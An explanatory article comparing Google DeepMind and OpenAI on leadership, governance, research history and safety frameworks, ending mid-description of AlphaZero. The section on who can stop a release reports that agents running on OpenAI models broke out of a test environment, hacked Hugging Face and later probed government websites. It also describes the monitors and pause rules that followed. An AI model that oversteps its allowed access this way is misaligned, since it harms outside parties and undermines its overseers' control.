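# Google DeepMind and OpenAI compared: leadership, research strategy and how to judge which lab is likely to lead

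## The two labs and what it means to lead

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the few organisations that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or come close to the most capable available at a given time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew out of the London start-up DeepMind and makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on them. Both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though they define the term differently.

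- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman start DeepMind.
- 2014: Google buys it.
- December 2015: OpenAI announces itself as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.
- August 2026: Hassabis gives up the chief executive's post for the chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, takes charge.

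Hassabis recalled in a staff memo, published on the day of the merger, that many people regarded general AI as science fiction in 2010 (Google DeepMind, 2023). Five years later, on 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit, with start-up-style pay for the researchers.

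OpenAI (2015) announced its founding that December, with $1 billion in commitments from its backers and a promise to share any patents with the world. The announcement does not mention Google or DeepMind. OpenAI wrote only that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

The founders were blunter in private. On launch day Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, to pay whatever the best people cost or "get whipped by Deepmind", and complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a September 2017 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, the research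 director, who was also writing on Brockman's behalf. Sutskever agreed that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but argued that a lab founded to prevent one should not adopt a structure that would allow Musk to create another. According to OpenAI, Musk said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one alone.

OpenAI published part of this correspondence to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but much weaker evidence of what DeepMind intended.

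### How a frontier model is made

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. Engineers gather a very large body of text, code and images and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1 and a *p* of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. The training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason as by-products, because they all help it predict the next token.

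After pretraining, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training gives it its behaviour and many of its skills. Labs do some of this by showing the model good answers to copy. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful approaches likelier. Labs also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. On the release page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a flagship model of 2026, OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a model act as people intend.

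Labs decide separately when to release a model and to whom. OpenAI gave Astra to a few organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. Anthropic, the third company in this contest, went further and released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for Mythos. So outsiders can end up testing a different product from the one the lab has, even when the underlying model is the same.

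Labs use compute, meaning computing operations or the chips that supply them, to test designs in small experiments, do the big pretraining run, make the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and answer users. Researchers choose the design, the data and the tasks to reward, and they have to guess which small-scale results will hold at full scale. Their ideas change how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute, the usual way to combine the two, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A lab with a third of its rival's chips but a method four times as efficient is ahead on this measure, with 4/3 of the rival's effective compute.

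OpenAI's founders argued early on about which ingredient of progress matters most, and Sutskever's emphasis changed considerably in about a year. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released, Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters of chips, though worth having, "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In between, engineers had learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, making it a hundred times larger than a single machine could manage in similar time. Before that, a big cluster only let a lab run many small experiments at once, and a university could keep up.

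A month later, in a memo asking a funder for more hardware, Sutskever compared the labs' computing resources. Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most labs train on) and OpenAI had 600. DeepMind allotted about 50 to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Its quotas apparently shrank when Brain ran large jobs. These are a competitor's estimates, and the same memo predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. Still, its argument for more compute is serious. Sutskever conceded that several key ideas were missing but held that researchers with fast enough computers would find them, as physicists would with a big enough particle accelerator. On that view, researchers still have to find the ideas, and compute determines how quickly they can.

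### Four meanings of "the lead"

People who say a lab is ahead may be judging it by its best released model, its best unreleased model, its research, or its number of users. A lab can be first in one of these without being first in the others.

Released models are the easiest to compare, because anyone can test them. A lab has a model lead when its model is the most capable at a given moment, and analysts measure that lead in points on an index or in months. In November 2026 Anthropic held the lead on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that model first of 74.

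Public rankings leave out unreleased models, which labs use internally and outsiders cannot test. OpenAI previewed GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results for weeks before releasing it, according to the newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. Once outsiders could test the model, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many standard tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. So just before the launch, Anthropic was ahead among the models customers could use, but OpenAI had a better one it had not yet released. Outsiders could not know whether Anthropic or Google had an even stronger unreleased model, and every public ranking is subject to the same uncertainty.

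A lab can lead in research results without having the top-ranked model. Within days of Fable 5.2 taking first place, Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof in the Yang–Mills problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematical physics. Anthropic then had the top-ranked model, while OpenAI had the most striking result. That split lasted ten days, until volunteer mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude (Linford, 2026, *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*). Both results are in mathematics. Comparing labs on new methods for building AI would require a different count, which is harder to make because labs no longer publish everything that works.

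The spring of 2023 is the clearest example of a lab leading by widest use. ChatGPT was the chatbot that the public knew and used, and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger of Google's two teams as a move to keep from falling behind. Yet Google had the stronger research record in the same technology, and its own researchers had invented the design ChatGPT ran on. Use is also hard to measure, because ranking the labs by people, hours, revenue or tasks completed may give different winners, and Google can put a model in front of people who came only to search.

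Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI can show which of the two is ahead, but not whether either leads the field. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In early October, it ranked Anthropic first on the Intelligence Index and Google first on Arena, a public ranking based on people's blind votes between two models' answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the Intelligence Index by the end of that month. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 regained first place in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

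In late 2026, Anthropic's best public model matches or beats the best from both older labs on the main indices, but it does not lead on every test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

### Decisive advances

A decisive advance, unlike those changes at the top, forces competitors to work differently. It is a new method or system that they must copy to stay competitive. The standard example is the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer weighs every token in a passage against the others and can process them all in parallel during training. Every lab named so far builds on this design, and the T in GPT stands for transformer.

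The lab with the leading model is not necessarily the one most likely to make the next decisive advance, partly because of timing. A model's score reflects decisions the lab made months earlier about when to start a training run and how much to spend on it. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic decided at the end of November 2026 to delay pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The delay could easily give a rival the model lead for part of 2027, but it has no obvious bearing on whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind makes the next advance as important as the transformer.

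Advances also spread, so the lab that makes one may not be the one that profits from it. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI built the product that made it famous. Decisive advances are also harder to forecast than index rankings, because the top of an index can change in a month, while decisive advances come years apart and leave only a handful of cases to learn from. The conditions that favour these advances may also differ from those that favour a high ranking. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, credits Google's cash with giving DeepMind's scientists room for speculative research that did not have to earn money soon, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. If big ideas come from patient exploration, a lab could rank third on every index and still be the most likely to make the next decisive advance.

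There is also a reasonable case that having the best model helps a lab make the next decisive advance. A better model brings in revenue, which buys compute, and if Sutskever was right in 2017, compute speeds up the search for ideas. More directly, labs now use their models to do AI research. Benaich cites Anthropic's own measurements, in which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people still setting the tasks and supervising. Latent Space reported that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern carries out other people's ideas, but if models start to supply the ideas as well, the lab with the best unreleased model becomes the favourite to make the next decisive advance, and the two questions become one. As of October, Benaich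 judged that nobody had yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous improvement of that kind.

Either kind of lead results from a long chain of causes. Whoever controls a lab sets its goals and budget, which shape what research it pursues, how much compute it can build or rent, and whether its best people stay. Those who stay now give part of their work to AI models, so the quality of the current model affects the next one. Test scores and rankings come last, usually months after the choices that produced them.

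## Who owns and runs each lab

Google DeepMind is a division of a listed company, and OpenAI is a company controlled by a charitable foundation. Both have a clear formal chain of command, but those in charge have not always used their power or kept it. DeepMind's scientists had a lot of freedom for years, though their owner could have ended it at any time. OpenAI's non-profit board used its greatest power, removing the chief executive, once, when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats when he returned.

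### Google DeepMind before August 2026

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Alphabet, the holding company that Google's founders set up in 2015, now owns DeepMind. Alphabet is publicly traded, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each and together hold a little over half of all votes. If they agreed, they could replace Alphabet's directors even if every other shareholder objected.

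Before selling to Google, DeepMind's founders asked it to keep their technology out of military and intelligence work and to let an ethics board oversee its use. Google agreed to both conditions but never published the board's membership. By later accounts, the board met only once, in 2015.

The military condition lost its force more slowly. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that wording in February 2025. The 2014 promise, whatever its legal weight, did not stop Google from signing a deal in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers,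 asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Some London staff started a union drive in May to regain leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead.

DeepMind's leaders also tried to free the lab from Google's control. In their last serious attempt, from 2019 to 2021, they proposed a legal structure like those non-profits use, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. OpenAI's founders had used much the same argument against DeepMind. Google was paying for the lab and had little reason to agree. It ended the talks in April 2021 and left oversight of DeepMind's work to a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

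The merger with Google Brain two years later gave Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the combined unit, many more people and commercial work for them to do. Gemini became the main project, and Google put it into Search, its cloud business and a chatbot app. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026, with reporting by Reuters) describes Google as gradually reducing the lab's autonomy since the purchase so that its AI would power more products and earn more money.

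### The handover of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Hassabis presented the move as his own decision, writing that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to hand over daily operations to have time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role and Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements.

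Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and founded its deep-learning team, took over with the title of senior vice president. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes his memo telling staff that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap and that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company with several colleagues. Dean told The New York Times that outside a listed company he could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which fairly describes the limits on anyone still at Google.

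Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, so he decides, for example, how much of the next Gemini training run should go on programming skills. Pichai can overrule him. Hassabis can advise both of them but no longer runs operations. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Page and Brin's votes decide who sits on it.

Brin is also involved at much lower levels of the company. He came out of retirement to work on Google's AI, and one DeepMind engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, he told a town hall of several hundred employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. He had also been urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini. This influence doesn't appear on an organisation chart, but Brin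 holds about a quarter of the votes in the parent company, so the lab's managers will probably listen when he tells them what to work on, even if he doesn't make it an order.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power had moved from London to California and that the lab was losing part of its independence along with its chief executive. One called it a "small step" and saw it as part of a gradual trend. Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed all this, saying that Google DeepMind remains committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership will stay there, and that the lab will keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

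The engineers spoke anonymously and were clearly unhappy, and the spokesperson had reason to be reassuring, so the undisputed facts are better evidence. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, at Google's Californian headquarters, and nobody now has the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Two of Reuters' sources also said that Google told an all-hands meeting on 6 August that some teams would move from the lab to the main company. This is enough to conclude that day-to-day authority is now in California, whatever Google intended. It is weaker evidence about the lab's autonomy in research. Hassabis also reported to Pichai, so the reporting line from the lab to Google's chief executive is the same length as before.

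The Information argued that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu had really been running Google DeepMind day to day, while Hassabis was its public face and scientific visionary. Hassabis's own message supports this view, as he assured staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, though Google replied that he was present and worked both London and Californian hours.

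If The Information is right, the change of leader can explain very little of what Google DeepMind did next. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship model planned for June, was overdue by August because it trailed rivals in areas such as coding, and Kavukcuoglu was technical head at the time. Google had also announced before August that it was training Gemini 4. So the models that moved Google back up the rankings that autumn were well under way before he took the top job, and he deserves roughly as much credit for them as technical head as he does as leader.

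The handover could still change Google DeepMind's research priorities. Hassabis had enough standing, as a founder and Nobel laureate, to argue with Pichai for long-term scientific work that would not contribute to the next model. Kavukcuoglu has a long research record, but he has said his priority is the Gemini roadmap. A shift away from long-term science would first affect the projects that Google DeepMind starts or drops in 2027, so index scores from November 2026 cannot show whether it is happening.

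### How OpenAI came to have a foundation on top

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose directors answered to no shareholders. It could not raise money by selling shares, and by 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers they needed. In March 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board, which still owed its duty to OpenAI's mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

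On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members voted for this: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and two directors from outside the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat and received almost no warning. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat.

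OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and nobody took that right from them, but they had no way to keep the staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact. The directors gave employees no examples of what Altman had done, and a board that explained itself might have kept more of them, so the case does not prove that no board could ever remove an OpenAI chief executive. Still, any later director who considers overruling Altman knows that the last attempt failed.

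OpenAI then changed its structure again, because investors disliked the cap on their returns. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's control, but OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under a compromise completed on 28 October 2025, the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's power comes from a separate right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, not from its shareholding.

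The foundation's power to overrule the company was a weak check at the time of the conversion, because nearly the same people sat on both boards. As of July 2026, The Information listed eight directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Adebayo Ogunlesi, former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone and Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter.

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the main legal threat to this arrangement. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund, but the jury found against him in May 2026 and the new structure stayed in place.

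OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described a listing as possible within the year. Altman ruled that out in September, citing the work that safety and alignment would require as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Public fear of AI disaster had risen sharply in the preceding days (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). OpenAI now plans to list in 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) mentioned a 2027 target in August, so the date had probably slipped before Altman explained the delay.

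### Who decides what OpenAI works on

The most important people at OpenAI are Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the president, who returned with him in 2023; Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024; and Mark Chen, the chief research officer since March 2025. All four still held those roles in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's statements and press coverage.

Altman defined Chen's job in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) as driving scientific progress, advancing the frontier in both capability and safety, and tying research closely to products. Pachocki's influence is less clear from his title. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, treats him as the head of research, while *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, says Chen oversees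 the research teams. These accounts can both be true if Pachocki chooses the long-term research directions and Chen manages the people who pursue them, which is how the two jobs are usually divided. One such direction is the reasoning models that OpenAI now builds on. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project named RLSlow produced the first results that made him and a colleague confident the approach would scale.

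Brockman's position changed most during 2026. In July, The Information's organisation chart showed him reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By late August Parekh, summarising an article in The Verge, described him as the person who really ran daily operations and who took on more responsibility with every departure. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026) reports one of those expansions of his role. Brockman told reporters in July that he had focused the previous year on computing and building the models, and had since moved on to what he called the "compute-powered economy".

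The departures came close together:

| Executive | Post | Departure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Altman's deputy, in charge of ChatGPT products | July, after medical leave; still an adviser |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams | July |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer until April, then special projects | August |
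| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | August |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | By August |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, earlier head of mission alignment | By August |

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the changes mostly to strategy, though one of its sources called them an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. This account fits Dresser's case. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman called her in August, eight months into her job, to tell her it was ending. Her successor, Dali Rajic, came from Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Google. The account fits the safety staff less well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes Heidecke's exit as a resignation, and Axios cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful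 models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

OpenAI lost its commercial leadership and much of its safety leadership in one summer, but Pachocki and Chen, who direct its research, stayed. Google DeepMind replaced the head of the whole lab with the man who already led its work on models. Both labs therefore had more continuity in research direction in 2026 than the headlines suggested.

### Two code reds

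Google declared a "code red", a company-wide emergency, in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, because it feared for its search business. OpenAI declared its own three years later, when Gemini 3 had overtaken its models and the Gemini app was gaining users quickly.

Google's first response to ChatGPT was fast but poor. Pichai announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and an error in its first advertisement contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value. Google opened Bard to the public in March, merged its two AI labs in April and released the first Gemini models in December. A Gemini model first clearly led the field in November 2025.

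OpenAI moved faster, though it had less to do. At the start of December 2025, about two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, Altman told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant named Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, but it had been developing the model for months, so Altman's order can at most have sped up its release. The episode does show that Altman could reorder the whole company's priorities with one memo, since nearly everything OpenAI sells depends on ChatGPT.

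So the difference between three years and ten days greatly exaggerates OpenAI's advantage in speed. Google had to build a product, combine two competing laboratories, and protect a search business that a chatbot might undermine. Google's second scramble, in 2026, is a fairer test. Gemini 4 Carbon led a major index by the end of October, about six months after Brin's April town hall. The merged lab can evidently change course much faster than the separate ones could.

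An emergency also focuses a lab on whatever its rival has just done well. One engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat while its competitors pulled ahead in coding. If that account is right, the priorities of the first code red helped cause the second crisis.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has written down its procedure in more detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for the most dangerous capabilities, sets two levels. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it, even if nobody plans a release. The decision then passes through three groups:

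1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards. It judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decision.

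Of the three, only that committee can overrule Altman. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, reported in 2024 that it had gained the authority to delay launches. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in 2025, the committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it. There is no public case of it doing so.

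The rules were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House about the delay. An official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI shared this information voluntarily.

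OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

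In both accounts OpenAI writes "we" throughout and doesn't name who ordered the pause. It is more specific about when junior staff should stop work. Automated monitors now check training runs that use tools, and the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams on duty. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. This gives them the power to stop a single run that looks dangerous, but not a product launch.

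OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A spokesperson promised that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. Chen told MIT Technology Review that the earlier hacks were accidents that happened while he was in charge, and that they came from one cluster of tests in May and June, under procedures OpenAI had since abandoned. He had moved between 5% and 10% of computing resources away from training.

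So OpenAI can stop itself, even at some loss, when its leaders agree that it should. It is much less clear whether anyone could stop it against their wishes, partly because they also write the rules. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). It began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that tested for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, as Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team*. New laws may make such changes easier to follow. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's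 and the European Union's rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

Google DeepMind's counterpart is its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, the lab draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve. Pichai can stop any release, and presumably so can Kavukcuoglu. Nobody outside the company has a veto comparable to that of OpenAI's foundation. Google's best-known recent delay, of Gemini 3.5 Pro, resulted from tests of the model's quality. There is therefore even less public evidence of a safety veto at Google than at OpenAI.

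### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI also promised in its April 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It wanted to prevent a final race in which each lab cuts its safety work for fear of losing. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

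OpenAI appointed nobody to judge whether the promise's conditions had been met. Someone would have to decide that the rival's values were acceptable, that its safety work was serious and that its chance of success had passed 50%, all without an agreed definition of AGI. In practice, OpenAI's own leaders would decide, and keeping the promise would mean giving up their company's independence and much of its investors' money. Google DeepMind has made no such pledge in public.

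The closest anyone has come to acting on the idea was in the 2023 crisis, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about replacing him and merging the two companies. Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-minded lab, turned them down. The board was trying to resolve an emergency and is not known to have invoked the charter, but the plan would have had much the same effect as invoking it.

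By 2026 the trigger for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI no longer looked remote. Hassabis told his staff in August that AGI felt close, and Anthropic, the obvious candidate for such a rival, had the top-ranked public model for much of the year. OpenAI reacted by competing harder. Brockman rebuilt its leadership that summer in the hope of overtaking Anthropic among business customers, according to Axios' source. Nobody had shown that any rival had even odds of reaching AGI within two years, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that the promise did not yet apply. But with no judge and no agreed measure, OpenAI could keep putting the promise off.

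In 2018 OpenAI promised to step aside whether or not anyone else did the same, but its leaders have since turned to a different response to the same race. In September Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Around the start of December Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Every lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

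## Research before ChatGPT: game-playing agents and large language models

For most of the decade before ChatGPT, DeepMind tried to reach general AI through agents, programs that take actions and learn from rewards. It trained them mostly on games. OpenAI built game-playing agents too, but from 2018 it put more and more of its effort into networks that predict text. That work led to ChatGPT, though Google and DeepMind had invented many of the methods it needed.

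### Agents that learn from a score

DeepMind's first famous result came in December 2013, a month before Google bought the company. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image, the score and the list of possible moves. Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind.

Their deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates Q(s, a) for every action a in a situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can expect from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each move, the training program compares the estimate with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a move earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 10 and the discount γ is 0.99, the target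 is 10.9. If the network had estimated 8, the program raises the estimate slightly.

Earlier attempts to combine this kind of learning with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical. DeepMind stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. With the same design and settings for all seven games, DQN beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and training on Breakout did not help a network play Pong.

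Go was a much harder target, because it has too many possible positions for brute calculation and nobody had written down what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, which appeared in January 2016, after he had co-founded OpenAI. That March, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) dates the modern era of AI from that match. As a founder of DeepMind he is bound to rate it highly, and today's chatbots descend mainly from other work, but the match did convince many people that learning systems could beat experts at something difficult.

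### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaGo's successors dropped the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, which started with random play and the rules and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single method. It repeats this loop:

1. **Evaluate.** Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
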